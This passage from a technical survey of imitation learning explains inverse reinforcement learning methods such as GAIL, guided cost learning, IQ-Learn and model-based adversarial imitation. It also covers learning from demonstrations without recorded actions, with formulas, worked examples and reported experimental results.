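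Google's *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reduces the computation needed to plan on a known map. It uses probabilistic planning only for a set number of steps from the demonstrated route, then switches to an ordinary shortest-path search, which takes much less computation. It also starts the backward pass from the values of the best routes, so the calculation needs fewer iterations.

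Most IRL methods still contain the loop. In the algorithm from *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sevriukov, Barabanova et al., 2026), each round trains a policy with a standard RL method, collects new runs with it and updates the reward once. The update formula assumes the policy is optimal for the current reward, so stopping training early makes the update less accurate. GAIL and guided cost learning avoid solving the whole RL problem between reward updates. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) tries to extract the reward from the demonstrations without a loop.

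### Why a few demonstrations can be enough

A driver who never touches the verge gives BC no example of steering back from it. IRL compares whole trajectories, and the driver's trajectories stay in the lane throughout. If the learned reward favours the lane, a planner that knows the dynamics can calculate which steering angle brings the car back from the verge without an expert example. A learner that doesn't know the dynamics can find the angle by trial and error in the environment.

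IRL needs fewer demonstrations than BC partly because it has access to the environment, but also because the reward class and the dynamics together rule out most policies before the learner sees any demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that under deterministic dynamics, maximum entropy IRL gives the same answer as BC with log loss when BC can choose only policies that are optimal for some reward in the permitted class plus a bonus for randomness.

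Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when a reward with d features explains the expert's behaviour, the mismatch between the IRL learner's runs and the expert's shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. BC has the same rate if d features are enough to describe the policy. IRL therefore needs fewer demonstrations when the expert's goal is simpler than the expert's behaviour, and BC does better when the behaviour is simple but no available reward explains it. Taxi routes suit IRL because 22 weights account for trips between any two points in the city. These results count only expert data, not the environment interaction in the inner loop.

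### Using the reward again

A cloned policy imitates the expert's actions for one task, but a learned reward can be used to plan new actions when the task changes. If a street closes, a navigation program can delete it from the map and plan again with the same reward. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a model of the turns at each junction would need new probabilities for every destination and closure. They also used their reward to predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, by comparing how well that part fitted each possible destination.

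The Google Maps researchers chose IRL for this reason. In a town with 1,000 road segments and three possible turns from each, a reward table has 3,000 entries, while a table of policies for all 1,000 destinations has three million. Google's map has about 200 million segments. With IRL, the company can calculate each segment's reward in advance, store it and answer each request with a fast route search. A neural network policy would have to run at every step of every requested route.

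The researchers trained the reward on trips people had made with navigation switched on. Worldwide, the learned reward predicted a driver's exact route 49.6% of the time, compared with 42.8% when routes were predicted from travel time with hand-designed penalties.

The ambiguity of the reward limits how far it can transfer. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even unlimited recordings from one environment cannot settle which reward the expert has. For maximum entropy policies, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit. Leaving out the time index, it is

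r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

where ν can assign any number to each state. The added terms largely cancel over a run. For example, a driver might gain ten points on entering a tunnel and lose them on leaving it. Without discounting, the total for any trip that starts and ends outside the tunnel stays the same.

If ν is zero everywhere, the reward is r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s), which favours what the expert usually does. This fits the recordings perfectly but offers little more than a cloned policy. Suppose a commuter always turns right at a junction, and then the road they turn onto closes. A reward based on travel time would favour a detour, but this one still favours turning right.

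A reward built from a few features, such as distance and road type, usually cannot take this form, but the recordings still may not determine all its weights. If every motorway in the data has a toll, we cannot tell from the drivers' behaviour whether they dislike tolls or motorways, and the learned reward may fail in a region where motorways are free. Gleave and Toyer note that two rewards can also agree everywhere the expert went and lead to different actions elsewhere. This weakens the case for relying on IRL in states missing from the demonstrations.

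Researchers can add information to narrow the choice of reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns that a solver may still return a useless constant reward. It suggests penalising rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal, or choosing the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be bad. Researchers can also watch the expert in several environments, such as a region with tolls and one without. The algorithm in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses which environment to observe next. Each round requires new demonstrations, and the program then updates the reward and finds a policy for every candidate environment. A more transferable reward therefore requires more expert time and more runs of the inner loop.

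## Reducing the environment steps that inverse reinforcement learning needs

Classical IRL uses most of its environment steps to train policies for rewards that it soon discards. Two methods introduced in 2016 instead train the policy only briefly between reward updates.

### Updating the reward and the policy together

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, start from the maximum entropy model, in which a trajectory ζ with total reward r(ζ) has probability exp(r(ζ)) / Z. (They write in terms of a cost, which is a negative reward.) Z adds up exp(r(ζ)) over all trajectories, and is the reason the model needs an inner loop. Finn and colleagues estimate it from M sampled trajectories:

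Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(r(ζⱼ)) / q(ζⱼ)

Here q(ζ) is the probability that the sampling policy produces ζ. Dividing by q corrects for this policy producing some trajectories more often than others.

The estimate is best when q is proportional to exp(r(ζ)), because every sample then gives the same value, Z, and one sample would be enough. With a poor q, the samples miss the trajectories that contribute most to the sum. For example, a robot that moves its arm at random will hardly ever pour almonds from one cup into another.

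The ideal sampling policy is the maximum entropy policy for the current reward, which is exactly what the inner loop would compute. Guided cost learning approaches it gradually:

1. Start with a random controller, or one that roughly follows the average demonstration.
2. Run it a few times and add these runs to all the earlier ones.
3. Update the reward, using the demonstrations and all the runs so far.
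4. Improve the policy slightly for the new reward and return to step 2.

In step 4, the program fits a linear model of the dynamics at each moment of the task to the latest runs, then uses these models to calculate better motor commands. It limits how much the policy can change in one round, which also stops the policy from adapting too closely to a poor early reward.

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a real PR2 robot, which had to place a plate gently in a rack and pour almonds from one cup into another. People demonstrated each task 25 to 30 times by guiding the robot's arm by hand. A reward that the researchers wrote by hand for the plate task produced a fast movement that cracked a plate.

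With the learned reward, the robot placed the plate successfully every time after 90 practice runs. It practised pouring for 75 runs with the target cup in one position and 130 with it in another, and then poured successfully 84.7% of the time on average. An earlier method that did not adapt its sampling policy still never placed the plate successfully after 100 runs, and poured successfully only 10% of the time after 150. A real robot can complete about a hundred runs, whereas the lane-keeping car in the previous section needed 1,000 for each reward update.

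The method needs so few environment steps partly because it learns little beyond the current motion. Its linear models have to describe the dynamics well near the current trajectory, and its rewards often explain the demonstrations only locally. When Finn and colleagues kept the learned pouring reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch, the success rate fell to 34%. Repeating the joint training of reward and policy therefore worked better for a new cup position, but this gives up much of the reusability that makes a learned reward attractive.

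The reward function was a neural network, since a simpler reward function failed completely at pouring. A network with thousands of parameters can fit 25 demonstrations in many ways, so Finn and colleagues added a preference for rewards that change smoothly during a run and another for rewards that rise steadily as a demonstration approaches its goal.

### From rewards to occupancy measures

If the aim is only to act like the expert, the learner may not need to recover a reward at all. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reached this conclusion by asking what policy comes out when IRL finds a reward and RL then trains on it. Their answer uses the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits counting less:

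ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

Suppose a car spends 50 discounted steps in a certain state and steers left in 45 of them. Its occupancy measure for steering left in that state is 45, and its policy steers left there 45/50, or 90%, of the time. The occupancy measure thus determines the policy. It also determines the return, which is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a) over all state-action pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same return under any reward function.

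Ho and Ermon proved that if the reward can be any function of state and action, with no preference for some rewards over others, maximum entropy IRL followed by RL reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Together, the two stages find the highest-entropy policy for which ρ_π(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) at every state-action pair. IRL enforces this match by adjusting a separate reward value for each pair. If the learner steers left too rarely in some state, the reward for steering left there goes up. Classical IRL solves a whole RL problem after each change to the reward.

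Matching a few demonstrations exactly would be useless, because the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from them, and most pairs are missing. IRL must therefore allow some mismatch, and Ho and Ermon showed that each way of penalising rewards corresponds to a different measure of mismatch. Allowing only rewards that are weighted sums of features leads to matching feature averages, as Abbeel and Ng did. For their own method, GAIL, Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that leads to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how easily two distributions can be told apart.

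A neural network called the discriminator estimates this by trying to tell them apart. Its output D(s, a) is the probability that a pair came from the learner and not from the expert. The objective is

E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and λ, which may be zero, sets its weight. Training adjusts the discriminator to make this expression large and the policy to make it small. For a given policy, the best discriminator is

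D(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a) / (ρ_π(s, a) + ρ_E(s, a))

and the learner's reward for a pair is −log D(s, a). If the learner visits a pair three times as often as the expert, D is 0.75 and the reward is 0.29. If the expert visits it three times as often as the learner, D is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. The learner therefore gains by shifting towards what the expert does more often.

Each round of training has three steps:

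1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator once, using these pairs and the expert's.
3. Adjust the policy once to earn more of the new reward.

For the third step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an RL method that prevents large changes in the policy. The next round starts from the resulting policy, so the method never solves an RL problem from scratch. The idea of training two networks against each other comes from generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images in a similar way.

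The drawback of GAIL is that it doesn't produce a reusable reward. Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere, so every state-action pair earns the same reward of 0.69. A navigation program couldn't use that reward to choose a route when a street closes.

### What GAIL saves and what it still spends

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using expert policies trained with RL on the true reward. They kept only about 50 state-action pairs from each expert run. The table shows the results for Hopper, a one-legged figure, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%. GAIL used 25 million environment steps in each task, while BC used none.

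| Expert runs | Pairs kept | Hopper, BC | Hopper, GAIL | HalfCheetah, BC | HalfCheetah, GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 200 | 1% | 101% | −4% | 101% |
| 11 | about 550 | 28% | 101% | 19% | 96% |
| 18 | about 900 | 54% | 101% | 63% | 106% |
| 25 | about 1,250 | 95% | 100% | 84% | 108% |

On a simulated humanoid with 17 controls, behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every dataset size tested. On Reacher, a simple two-jointed arm, however, behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

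Much of the difference comes from thinning out the recordings. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) used the same procedure in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, keeping one step in 20 to make imitation harder. They report that BC is competitive with GAIL when given full trajectories. Four complete runs of 1,000 steps contain 4,000 labels, and anyone recording an expert would normally keep them all. Keeping one step in 20 leaves 200, so the table is better evidence about learning from 200 labels than about learning from four demonstrations.

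GAIL needed 1.5 million environment steps for small tasks such as balancing a pole, 10 million for Reacher, 25 million for most of the walking and running tasks, and 75 million for the humanoid. At ten decisions a second, 25 million steps would take a real robot 29 days of nonstop practice, and 75 million would take 87. Ho and Ermon found that TRPO needed a comparable number of steps to train the experts on the true reward. GAIL replaces the long series of RL problems in classical IRL with about one, but solving it still takes about as many environment steps as ordinary RL.

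GAIL uses much of its environment interaction to find out which actions bring the learner closer to the expert. Ho and Ermon point out that a DAgger learner can ask the expert for those actions during training. They also expected that starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning would speed up GAIL's training considerably.

### Reusing old experience

GAIL uses each batch of steps for one update and then discards it, because both TRPO and the discriminator are designed to use data from the current policy. PPO, a later RL method, reduced the steps needed from 25 million to about 10 million in one of Kostrikov and colleagues' comparisons, but it also discards its data.

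Discriminator-actor-critic keeps every environment step in a replay buffer. The discriminator learns to separate the expert's state-action pairs from random samples of the buffer. The policy learns with TD3, an RL method that can use steps taken by older policies. Whenever training draws an old step from the buffer, the latest discriminator calculates a new reward for it.

In principle, this compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies instead of the current one. Weighting each step by how likely the current policy is to take it would correct the comparison, but the weights are hard to estimate and can make training erratic. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out and found the method still worked well.

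Reusing experience reduced the number of environment steps by a factor of ten on average. With that reduction, a task that takes GAIL 25 million steps would take 2.5 million, or about three days at ten steps a second.

Kostrikov and colleagues also found a flaw in GAIL's rewards that affects how to read its results. The reward −log D is never negative, so a learner can earn more by making a run last longer. For example, suppose an expert drives into a car park and then into a bay, which ends the run, while a learner drives in, backs out, drives in again and then parks. For this learner, the best discriminator gives rewards of 0.69 for driving in, 0 for backing out and 1.10 for parking. Ignoring discounting, the expert's route earns 1.79 and the learner's detour earns 2.48, so RL will not correct the detour. Another common reward formula gives only negative rewards, which teaches the learner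 to end the run as soon as possible, for example by falling over.

In tasks such as Hopper, where a fall ends the run, any positive reward encourages the learner to stay upright. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that RL can often solve such tasks with a positive reward, whatever the discriminator has learned. Some of GAIL's success with four demonstrations may therefore have come from its reward being positive. In their version, the discriminator also learns a reward for the state after a run ends, so that reward can favour long or short runs depending on what the expert did.

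SQIL, which Reddy, Dragan and Levine introduced in 2019, reuses experience without a discriminator, a network that can be difficult to train. It stores the expert's steps alongside the learner's and assigns a fixed reward of 1 to the expert's steps and 0 to the learner's. The learner still has to act in the environment to collect its own steps.

### Learning from the demonstrations alone

IQ-Learn (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) can do without environment steps altogether. It learns a value function, Q, from which both a policy and a reward follow. In the maximum entropy model,

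π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)) and r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

where V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions. There is no inner loop because every Q comes with the policy that is optimal for its reward. ValueDICE, a slightly earlier method, makes a similar substitution in the problem of matching occupancy measures.

The objection to using these methods offline is that they can turn into BC. IRL looks for a reward under which the expert's return is as high as possible compared with the best the learner could get, which is V(s₁) with the entropy bonus included. For one recorded run, the difference is

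[Q(s₁, a₁) − γV(s₂)] + γ[Q(s₂, a₂) − γV(s₃)] + … − V(s₁)

Each V after the first now appears once with a minus sign, and can be moved into the next bracket:

[Q(s₁, a₁) − V(s₁)] + γ[Q(s₂, a₂) − V(s₂)] + …

Each bracket equals log π(a | s) for a recorded action, by the formula for the policy. So maximising the sum is the same as minimising BC's log loss, except that later steps have less weight. IQ-Learn also penalises large rewards, and the penalty depends on which state followed which in the recordings. Without this penalty, the offline version would be BC with a policy written in terms of Q.

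Rearranging the objective cannot add information about states the expert never visited. Viano and colleagues prove that a class of offline value-based methods, including popular ones, can fail to match the expert even with unlimited demonstrations. IQ-Learn and ValueDICE can both use environment steps when these are available, but doing so gives up the advantage of learning without interaction.

Swamy and colleagues raise a separate problem in their 2023 paper on IRL. Unlike a reward, a value function has to include the dynamics. A driver may have the same goals on a dry road and on ice, but braking late leads to very different returns. IRL can learn one reward from recordings on both roads, while a Q-based method also has to learn the effects of the ice and then remove them to recover the reward.

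### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues still have the learner practise against a reward, but they change where each practice run starts. They show why this matters with a tree-shaped task, in which the learner chooses a branch at every step until it reaches a leaf. The expert always goes left. Each candidate reward gives one point at a single leaf only, so the learner gets no reward along the way to guide it there.

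With two actions and a depth of 20, the tree has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. A learner that starts every run at the root may have to try all of them, which takes about 21 million steps for a single reward function. Each extra level doubles the number of leaves.

Suppose the learner can start from any state in the expert's demonstration, and the current reward gives the point for reaching the expert's leaf.

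1. Start at the expert's last fork and try both branches. Left earns the point, so the learner fixes that choice.
2. Start one fork earlier and try both branches, then follow the choice already fixed. Left earns the point again.
3. Continue in the same way back to the root.

Two trials at each of 20 forks make 40 trials. Their length rises from one step at the first fork to 20 steps at the last, for a total of 420 steps.

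This search would miss a point at some other leaf, since the expert's states don't lead there. That does no harm, because the expert wouldn't earn the point either. IRL only needs a learner that does as well as the expert under each candidate reward, so it doesn't have to find the best possible policy for each one. In an earlier draft, Swamy and colleagues wrongly concluded that the resets would not work for methods that train a policy afresh for each reward.

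In less idealised tasks, the learner needs many trials at each stage to average out randomness. The proven bound on environment steps per stage grows with the cube of the horizon and the square of the number of actions.

Always resetting the learner to the expert's states brings back a weakness of BC. The learner gets little training in the states its own early mistakes lead to, so its loss can again grow with εH², where ε is now its average training error. Ordinary IRL trains from the real starting point, and its loss grows only linearly with H.

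Even so, working backwards can do better than BC, because it takes into account what the learner's later choices lead to. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three rows, where the learner earns a point for every step it spends in the top two and the expert stays in the middle row. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step mistakenly moves down a row 10% of the time and its later policies go straight ahead. BC copies the expert by going straight on the first step, which loses about 60 points on average over 600 steps. The backward method tests the first step together with the faulty second one and learns to move up first, so it loses no points.

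In three simulated walking and running tasks, FILTER, the paper's practical algorithm, began half of its practice runs from an expert state and half from the normal start. In two large mazes, it worked best when every practice run began from an expert state, presumably because exploration is the main difficulty in a maze.

In four of the five tasks, FILTER found good policies with significantly fewer steps than a much improved version of GAIL. For walking and running, policy training lasted a million steps, with a new reward every 5,000. These counts exclude the four complete runs used for each reward update, which could add as many as 4,000 steps per update for either method. BC matched the expert on the original walking and running tasks with the same 25 demonstrations, so the researchers made the tasks harder by replacing some of the learner's actions with random ones.

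Such resets are impossible when every run has to begin from the same starting point. Even a simulator can only restore a state if the recording describes it completely. For example, a video of somebody carrying coffee shows where the cup is, but not exactly how the coffee is moving.

*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that avoids this. The learner starts its runs normally, but its policy trains on a mixture of its own steps and the expert's. The expert's steps direct the training towards useful states, so no one has to place the learner in them. The method again aims only to compete with the expert under each reward. The paper reports that it greatly reduces interaction with the environment.

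### Learned dynamics models

A learner can also use its environment steps to build a model of the dynamics, then practise in that model. The inner loop still runs, but it uses computation instead of environment steps. Guided cost learning does this with linear models that are accurate only near the current motion. Li, Zhou and Zhang analyse a more general version, MB-AIL, in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025).

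MB-AIL begins each round by running the current policy once. It updates the reward to favour the expert over the learner, then keeps every candidate model that fits the observed steps almost as well as the best one. It then pairs one of these models with any candidate policy, choosing the pair with the highest predicted return, and uses that policy for the next run.

Choosing the most optimistic plausible model makes the learner explore where it is uncertain. If one plausible model contains a shortcut through a car park, the learner drives there and either finds the shortcut or gathers evidence against that model. A learner that always relied on its best guess might never check whether the shortcut exists.

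Li and colleagues separate what the two kinds of data have to teach. Scale the rewards so that the highest possible return is 1, and let ε be the permitted loss. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, MB-AIL needs

σ_E² log|F| / ε² demonstrations and σ² d log|M| / ε² runs

where |F| is the number of candidate rewards and |M| the number of candidate models. The σ² terms are variances of the return, so both requirements shrink when outcomes are predictable. The number d reflects how much exploration it takes to tell the models apart. Neither formula contains the horizon, although a longer run naturally contains more steps.

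For the same kind of expert, BC needs σ_E² log|Π| / ε² demonstrations and no runs in the environment. If specifying a policy takes 10,000 bits and specifying a reward takes 100, MB-AIL needs about a hundredth as many demonstrations as BC, but it has to learn the environment's dynamics, which BC can ignore. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a practical version of MB-AIL needed no more environment steps than existing methods, and sometimes fewer.

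For tasks with a finite list of states, a method can be guaranteed to need fewer demonstrations if it is allowed an enormous amount of practice. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 model-based method by Xu and others that matches the demonstration count of Rajaraman and colleagues' MIMIC-MD without knowing the dynamics in advance. Ignoring constants, for the 600-step drive with 10,000 states, five steering angles and a permitted loss of 10%, BC needs 60 million demonstrations in the worst case. The model-based method needs about 2.4 million, plus some 30 trillion practice runs. A real car would need far fewer of both, because its states resemble one another.

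### How much interaction is unavoidable

Li and colleagues also prove a lower limit. For some tasks, any method that has N demonstrations needs at least on the order of

σ² (log|M|)² exp(−N) / ε²

runs in the environment. MB-AIL comes close to this when demonstrations are scarce, so no method could do much better on those tasks with so little expert data.

The limit shrinks quickly as the number of demonstrations N grows, because it contains the factor exp(−N). Four demonstrations reduce it by a factor of 55, and ten by a factor of 22,000. The proof therefore gives only a weak limit for a learner with dozens of demonstrations, which is consistent with the fact that BC can learn without any practice once it has enough data.

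Another 2025 result, by Moulin and colleagues, concerns learners that see the expert's states but not the actions. Li and colleagues report that the minimum number of interactions in this setting is on the order of d / ((1 − γ)²ε²), where d is the number of features describing the task. More demonstrations do not reduce this minimum. With 15 features and a permitted loss of 10% of the highest return, it is about 1,500 interactions, ignoring constants. The best guarantee that Li and colleagues cite for the same setting requires around 34 billion interactions if γ is 0.99, so it is still unclear how many such a learner needs.

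*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) extends GAIL to demonstrations without action labels by having the discriminator compare pairs of successive states. The learner still has to interact with the environment to find out which actions produce the changes from one state to the next.

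## Learning from demonstrations that lack recorded actions

In imitation from observation, the learner sees the expert's states, or only images of them, without the actions. For example, a film of a car taken from the pavement shows where the car went, but not how far the driver turned the wheel. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation*, divide the problem into perception (extracting useful information from the images) and control (finding actions that reproduce the behaviour). They say the main attraction is being able to learn from online videos of people performing tasks, which behavioural cloning cannot use directly.

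### Inferring the missing actions

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, fill in the labels by letting the learner find out what its own actions do. Their method, BCO, has four steps:

1. The learner acts at random and records each state, action and next state.
2. It trains an inverse dynamics model, P(a | s, s′), on these records. Given two successive states, the model estimates how likely each action is to have led from the first to the second.
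3. For each pair of successive states in the demonstrations, the learner takes the model's most likely action as the label.
4. It trains a policy by BC on the expert's states and the inferred labels.

If the car's heading swings slightly left in one step of the film, and similar swings during practice nearly always followed a steering angle of 2 degrees left, the label for that step is 2 degrees left.

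The inverse model uses only the part of the state that describes the learner's own body. In Reacher, for example, a simulated arm has to touch a target that moves between runs, and the model's input includes the arm but not the target. The same model can therefore label demonstrations of other tasks for that arm. The learner can also practise randomly before any demonstration exists, perhaps somewhere safer, so Torabi and colleagues separately count the steps taken before and after the demonstrations arrive.

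The basic version, BCO(0), takes no environment steps after the initial practice. BCO(α) continues in rounds. In each round it runs the cloned policy, uses the new records to improve the inverse model, relabels the demonstrations and clones again. α sets the length of each round as a fraction of the initial practice. The table gives average step counts with ten demonstrations for MountainCar (driving a car up a hill), Reacher and Ant (a simulated four-legged runner).

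| Task | Before the demonstrations | After, BCO(0) | After, α = 0.002 | After, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2,000 | 0 | 45,000 | 89,000 |
| Reacher | 5,000 | 0 | 221,000 | 1,056,000 |
| Ant | 500,000 | 0 | 940,000 | 5,000,000 |

GAIL and a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method received the expert's actions but needed at least 40 times as many steps to match BCO(0). On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, BCO(0) equalled the expert after 1,000 steps of practice. It did almost as well as GAIL on Ant and needed fewer demonstrations on Reacher, but it did worse than the other methods on MountainCar.

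A larger α improved the policies because the extra practice made the inferred labels more accurate, but it also cancelled much of the saving in environment interaction. At ten steps a second, Ant's initial practice would take a real robot 14 hours, and the rounds with α = 0.01 would add nearly six days.

### When practice teaches the wrong labels

A legged robot that moves at random mostly falls over, so its inverse model learns little about running. BCO also inherits BC's compounding error. In the experiments in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, BCO kept a double pendulum upright but did poorly on the walking and hopping tasks. The paper suggests that the learner strayed from the expert's behaviour while still getting to its feet, and so never learned to walk.

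In *Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration*, Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2020) tested BCO in mazes, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. BCO scored 0.88 in 3 by 3 mazes, −0.11 in 5 by 5 and −0.42 in 10 by 10. Wrongly inferred actions cannot fully explain the low scores, because BC trained on the true actions scored below zero in all three sizes.

Gavenski and colleagues identify two further problems. Retraining the inverse model on the misleading data that early policies produce can make the model worse, and a policy that always takes its most likely action can get stuck stepping left and right forever. Their method retrains on a mixture of random steps and steps from successful runs, and samples actions according to their estimated probabilities. It matched the expert in the two larger maze sizes but, unlike BCO, it requires information about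 whether each run reached the goal.

More practice does not always correct the labels. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, show why with Bayes' rule:

P(a | s, s′) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s)

The correct inverse model depends on π, the policy that collected the data. Suppose a gentle turn on an icy bend keeps the car in its lane 90% of the time and a sharp turn 60%, and the film shows only whether the car stayed in its lane. The expert always turns gently. Random practice turns sharply 80% of the time, because most of the available angles are sharp. Out of 100 practice attempts, 48 sharp turns and 18 gentle ones keep the car in its lane. The inverse model therefore gives a 73% probability that the expert's turn was sharp and labels it that way. The cloned policy learns to turn sharply and leaves the lane four times as often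 as the expert.

The problem disappears if every action leads to its own distinct next state. Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021), in *MobILE*, point out that deterministic dynamics do not guarantee this. A car pressed against a high kerb may stay put whether the wheel is turned 10 degrees or 20. The inferred label is then arbitrary, which does no harm if the reward depends only on states. If the actions matter too, for instance because one wears out the tyres, we cannot tell from the film which one the expert preferred.

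Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, describe the loss of information more generally. For methods modelled on GAIL, they prove that the gap between learning with and without actions comes from inverse dynamics disagreement, which is the difference between the actions the learner and the expert would use to produce the same changes of state. *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* (2020) proves that this disagreement approaches zero in robot tasks with no randomness or only a bounded amount. In such tasks, a learner that reproduces the expert's changes of state loses almost nothing, but it still needs practice to find the actions that produce them.

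### Comparing changes of state

GAIfO, the extension of GAIL from *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, does without labels altogether. Its discriminator sees two successive states, so GAIL's objective, leaving out the entropy term, becomes

E_π[log D(s, s′)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, s′))]

and the learner's reward is −log D(s, s′). The learner therefore earns more for causing the same changes as the expert, whichever actions it uses.

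Comparing single states would not be enough. Torabi and colleagues give the example of two agents that move around a ring at the same speed in opposite directions. Both visit every position equally often, but pairs of successive positions show which way each agent is moving.

GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL on four simulated tasks, although only GAIL had the expert's actions. GAIfO did much better than BCO on three of them: swinging up a pendulum, hopping and walking. Because GAIfO trains by running its own policy, it can correct early deviations that BCO never learns to handle.

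The researchers also tested GAIfO on images. A single image does not show speed, so they gave the discriminator three successive frames and the policy four. GAIfO performed worse than the expert, which had learned from exact state measurements, but as well as a learner trained by RL on images with the true reward. The gap between GAIfO and the expert may therefore be due more to the images than to the missing actions and reward.

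These comparisons varied the number of demonstrations but did not measure how much practice GAIfO needed. Torabi, Geiger and colleagues (2019), in *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, say that adversarial methods often need too much practice for physical robots. They sped up learning on a robot arm with an RL method that, like guided cost learning, concentrates on improving particular trajectories. *DEALIO* (2021) also describes GAIfO's data needs as high. According to the 2019 survey, learning became much more efficient when the policy received the robot's internal state from its own sensors and only the discriminator worked from images.

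### Learning codes before actions

*Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (Edwards, Sahni and colleagues, 2019) presents ILPO, a method that learns from the demonstrations before it interacts with the environment. The researchers compare this to watching a friend play a video game and then picking up the controller. ILPO represents the unknown causes of the changes seen in the demonstrations with a small set of codes, called latent actions.

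1. For each recorded state, a network predicts one next state per code. Training corrects only the prediction closest to what happened, so each code comes to represent one kind of change. Correcting all the predictions would pull them towards the same average.
2. The network also learns how likely each code is in each state, by making the weighted average of its predictions match the expert's next state. This gives a policy written in codes, without any practice.
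3. The learner then acts in the environment. After each action, it finds the code whose prediction is closest to the result, and learns which real action goes with that code in that state.

Suppose a character can move one place left or right along a line. From the recordings, the learner derives one code for each movement and finds that the expert usually goes right. It then only has to discover which button moves the character right.

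With 50,000 recorded expert states, ILPO matched the expert in fewer than 100 steps on CartPole and Acrobot, which involves swinging up a two-link arm. On MountainCar it beat BCO but not the expert. It did the same on CoinRun, a platform game with seven actions, where it learned from images of 1,000 expert runs. The CoinRun results depended heavily on the network's random starting weights, with some learners solving the level almost immediately and others never learning it.

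ILPO assumes a limited set of discrete actions, such as button presses, and deterministic dynamics. It also works best when the expert's behaviour varies, because an expert who always does the same thing in a given state reveals the effect of only one action there. In Gavenski and colleagues' mazes, ILPO scored below a random policy in the two smaller sizes and only 0.26 in the largest.

### A different camera or body

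The film shows the car from the pavement, but a self-driving car sees the road from its own camera. The 2019 survey describes two ways to handle this difference in viewpoint. One is to train a network to translate images from the film's viewpoint to the learner's. This requires training images from both viewpoints, and the film supplies only one. The other is to train the discriminator to use features that do not reveal which camera took the picture.

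The film's frame rate can also differ from the rate at which the car makes decisions. If the film has five frames a second and the car makes ten decisions a second, the car makes two decisions between frames, so no single steering angle explains the change. One method in the survey lets the learner take several actions until it gets close enough to the state shown in the next frame.

Learning is harder when the learner's body differs from the expert's. Action-free methods have an advantage over BC here, because they don't require the learner to have the expert's controls. But *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) warns that the expert's changes of state may be impossible for a learner with different dynamics. For example, a lorry cannot take a bend the way a sports car does, however it steers, but GAIfO would still reward it for trying to match the car's motion. *Learning from Observation*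 (2025) calls the assumption that every expert transition is achievable one of the main limitations of earlier work.

*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) uses the robot's own experience to estimate which of the demonstrated changes the robot can make, and weights the discriminator's training by these estimates. The robot therefore needs some practice to determine which parts of the demonstration to copy.

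### What missing actions cost in theory

Watching an expert can still greatly reduce the practice a learner needs compared with RL alone. In a tree with 20 forks, like the one in the previous section, RL may need about a million runs. Sun and colleagues prove that a learner that has watched one expert run needs only about 20. At each fork, the learner tries one branch, and if that does not lead to the expert's next state, the other one must. Unlike the backward search, this method needs no resets.

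Sun and colleagues developed FAIL for less structured tasks. Like OVI, it learns a separate policy for each step in turn. At each step, it tries random actions and chooses a policy whose next states match the expert's as closely as possible, rather than asking the expert. The number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of actions but does not depend on the number of states.

With a million practice steps, FAIL did much better than a version of GAIL without actions on two tasks that gave a reward only for reaching a target. It did worse than GAIL in some tests on a simulated swimmer, where runs were longer. FAIL learns a new policy for every step, so long runs take a lot of training.

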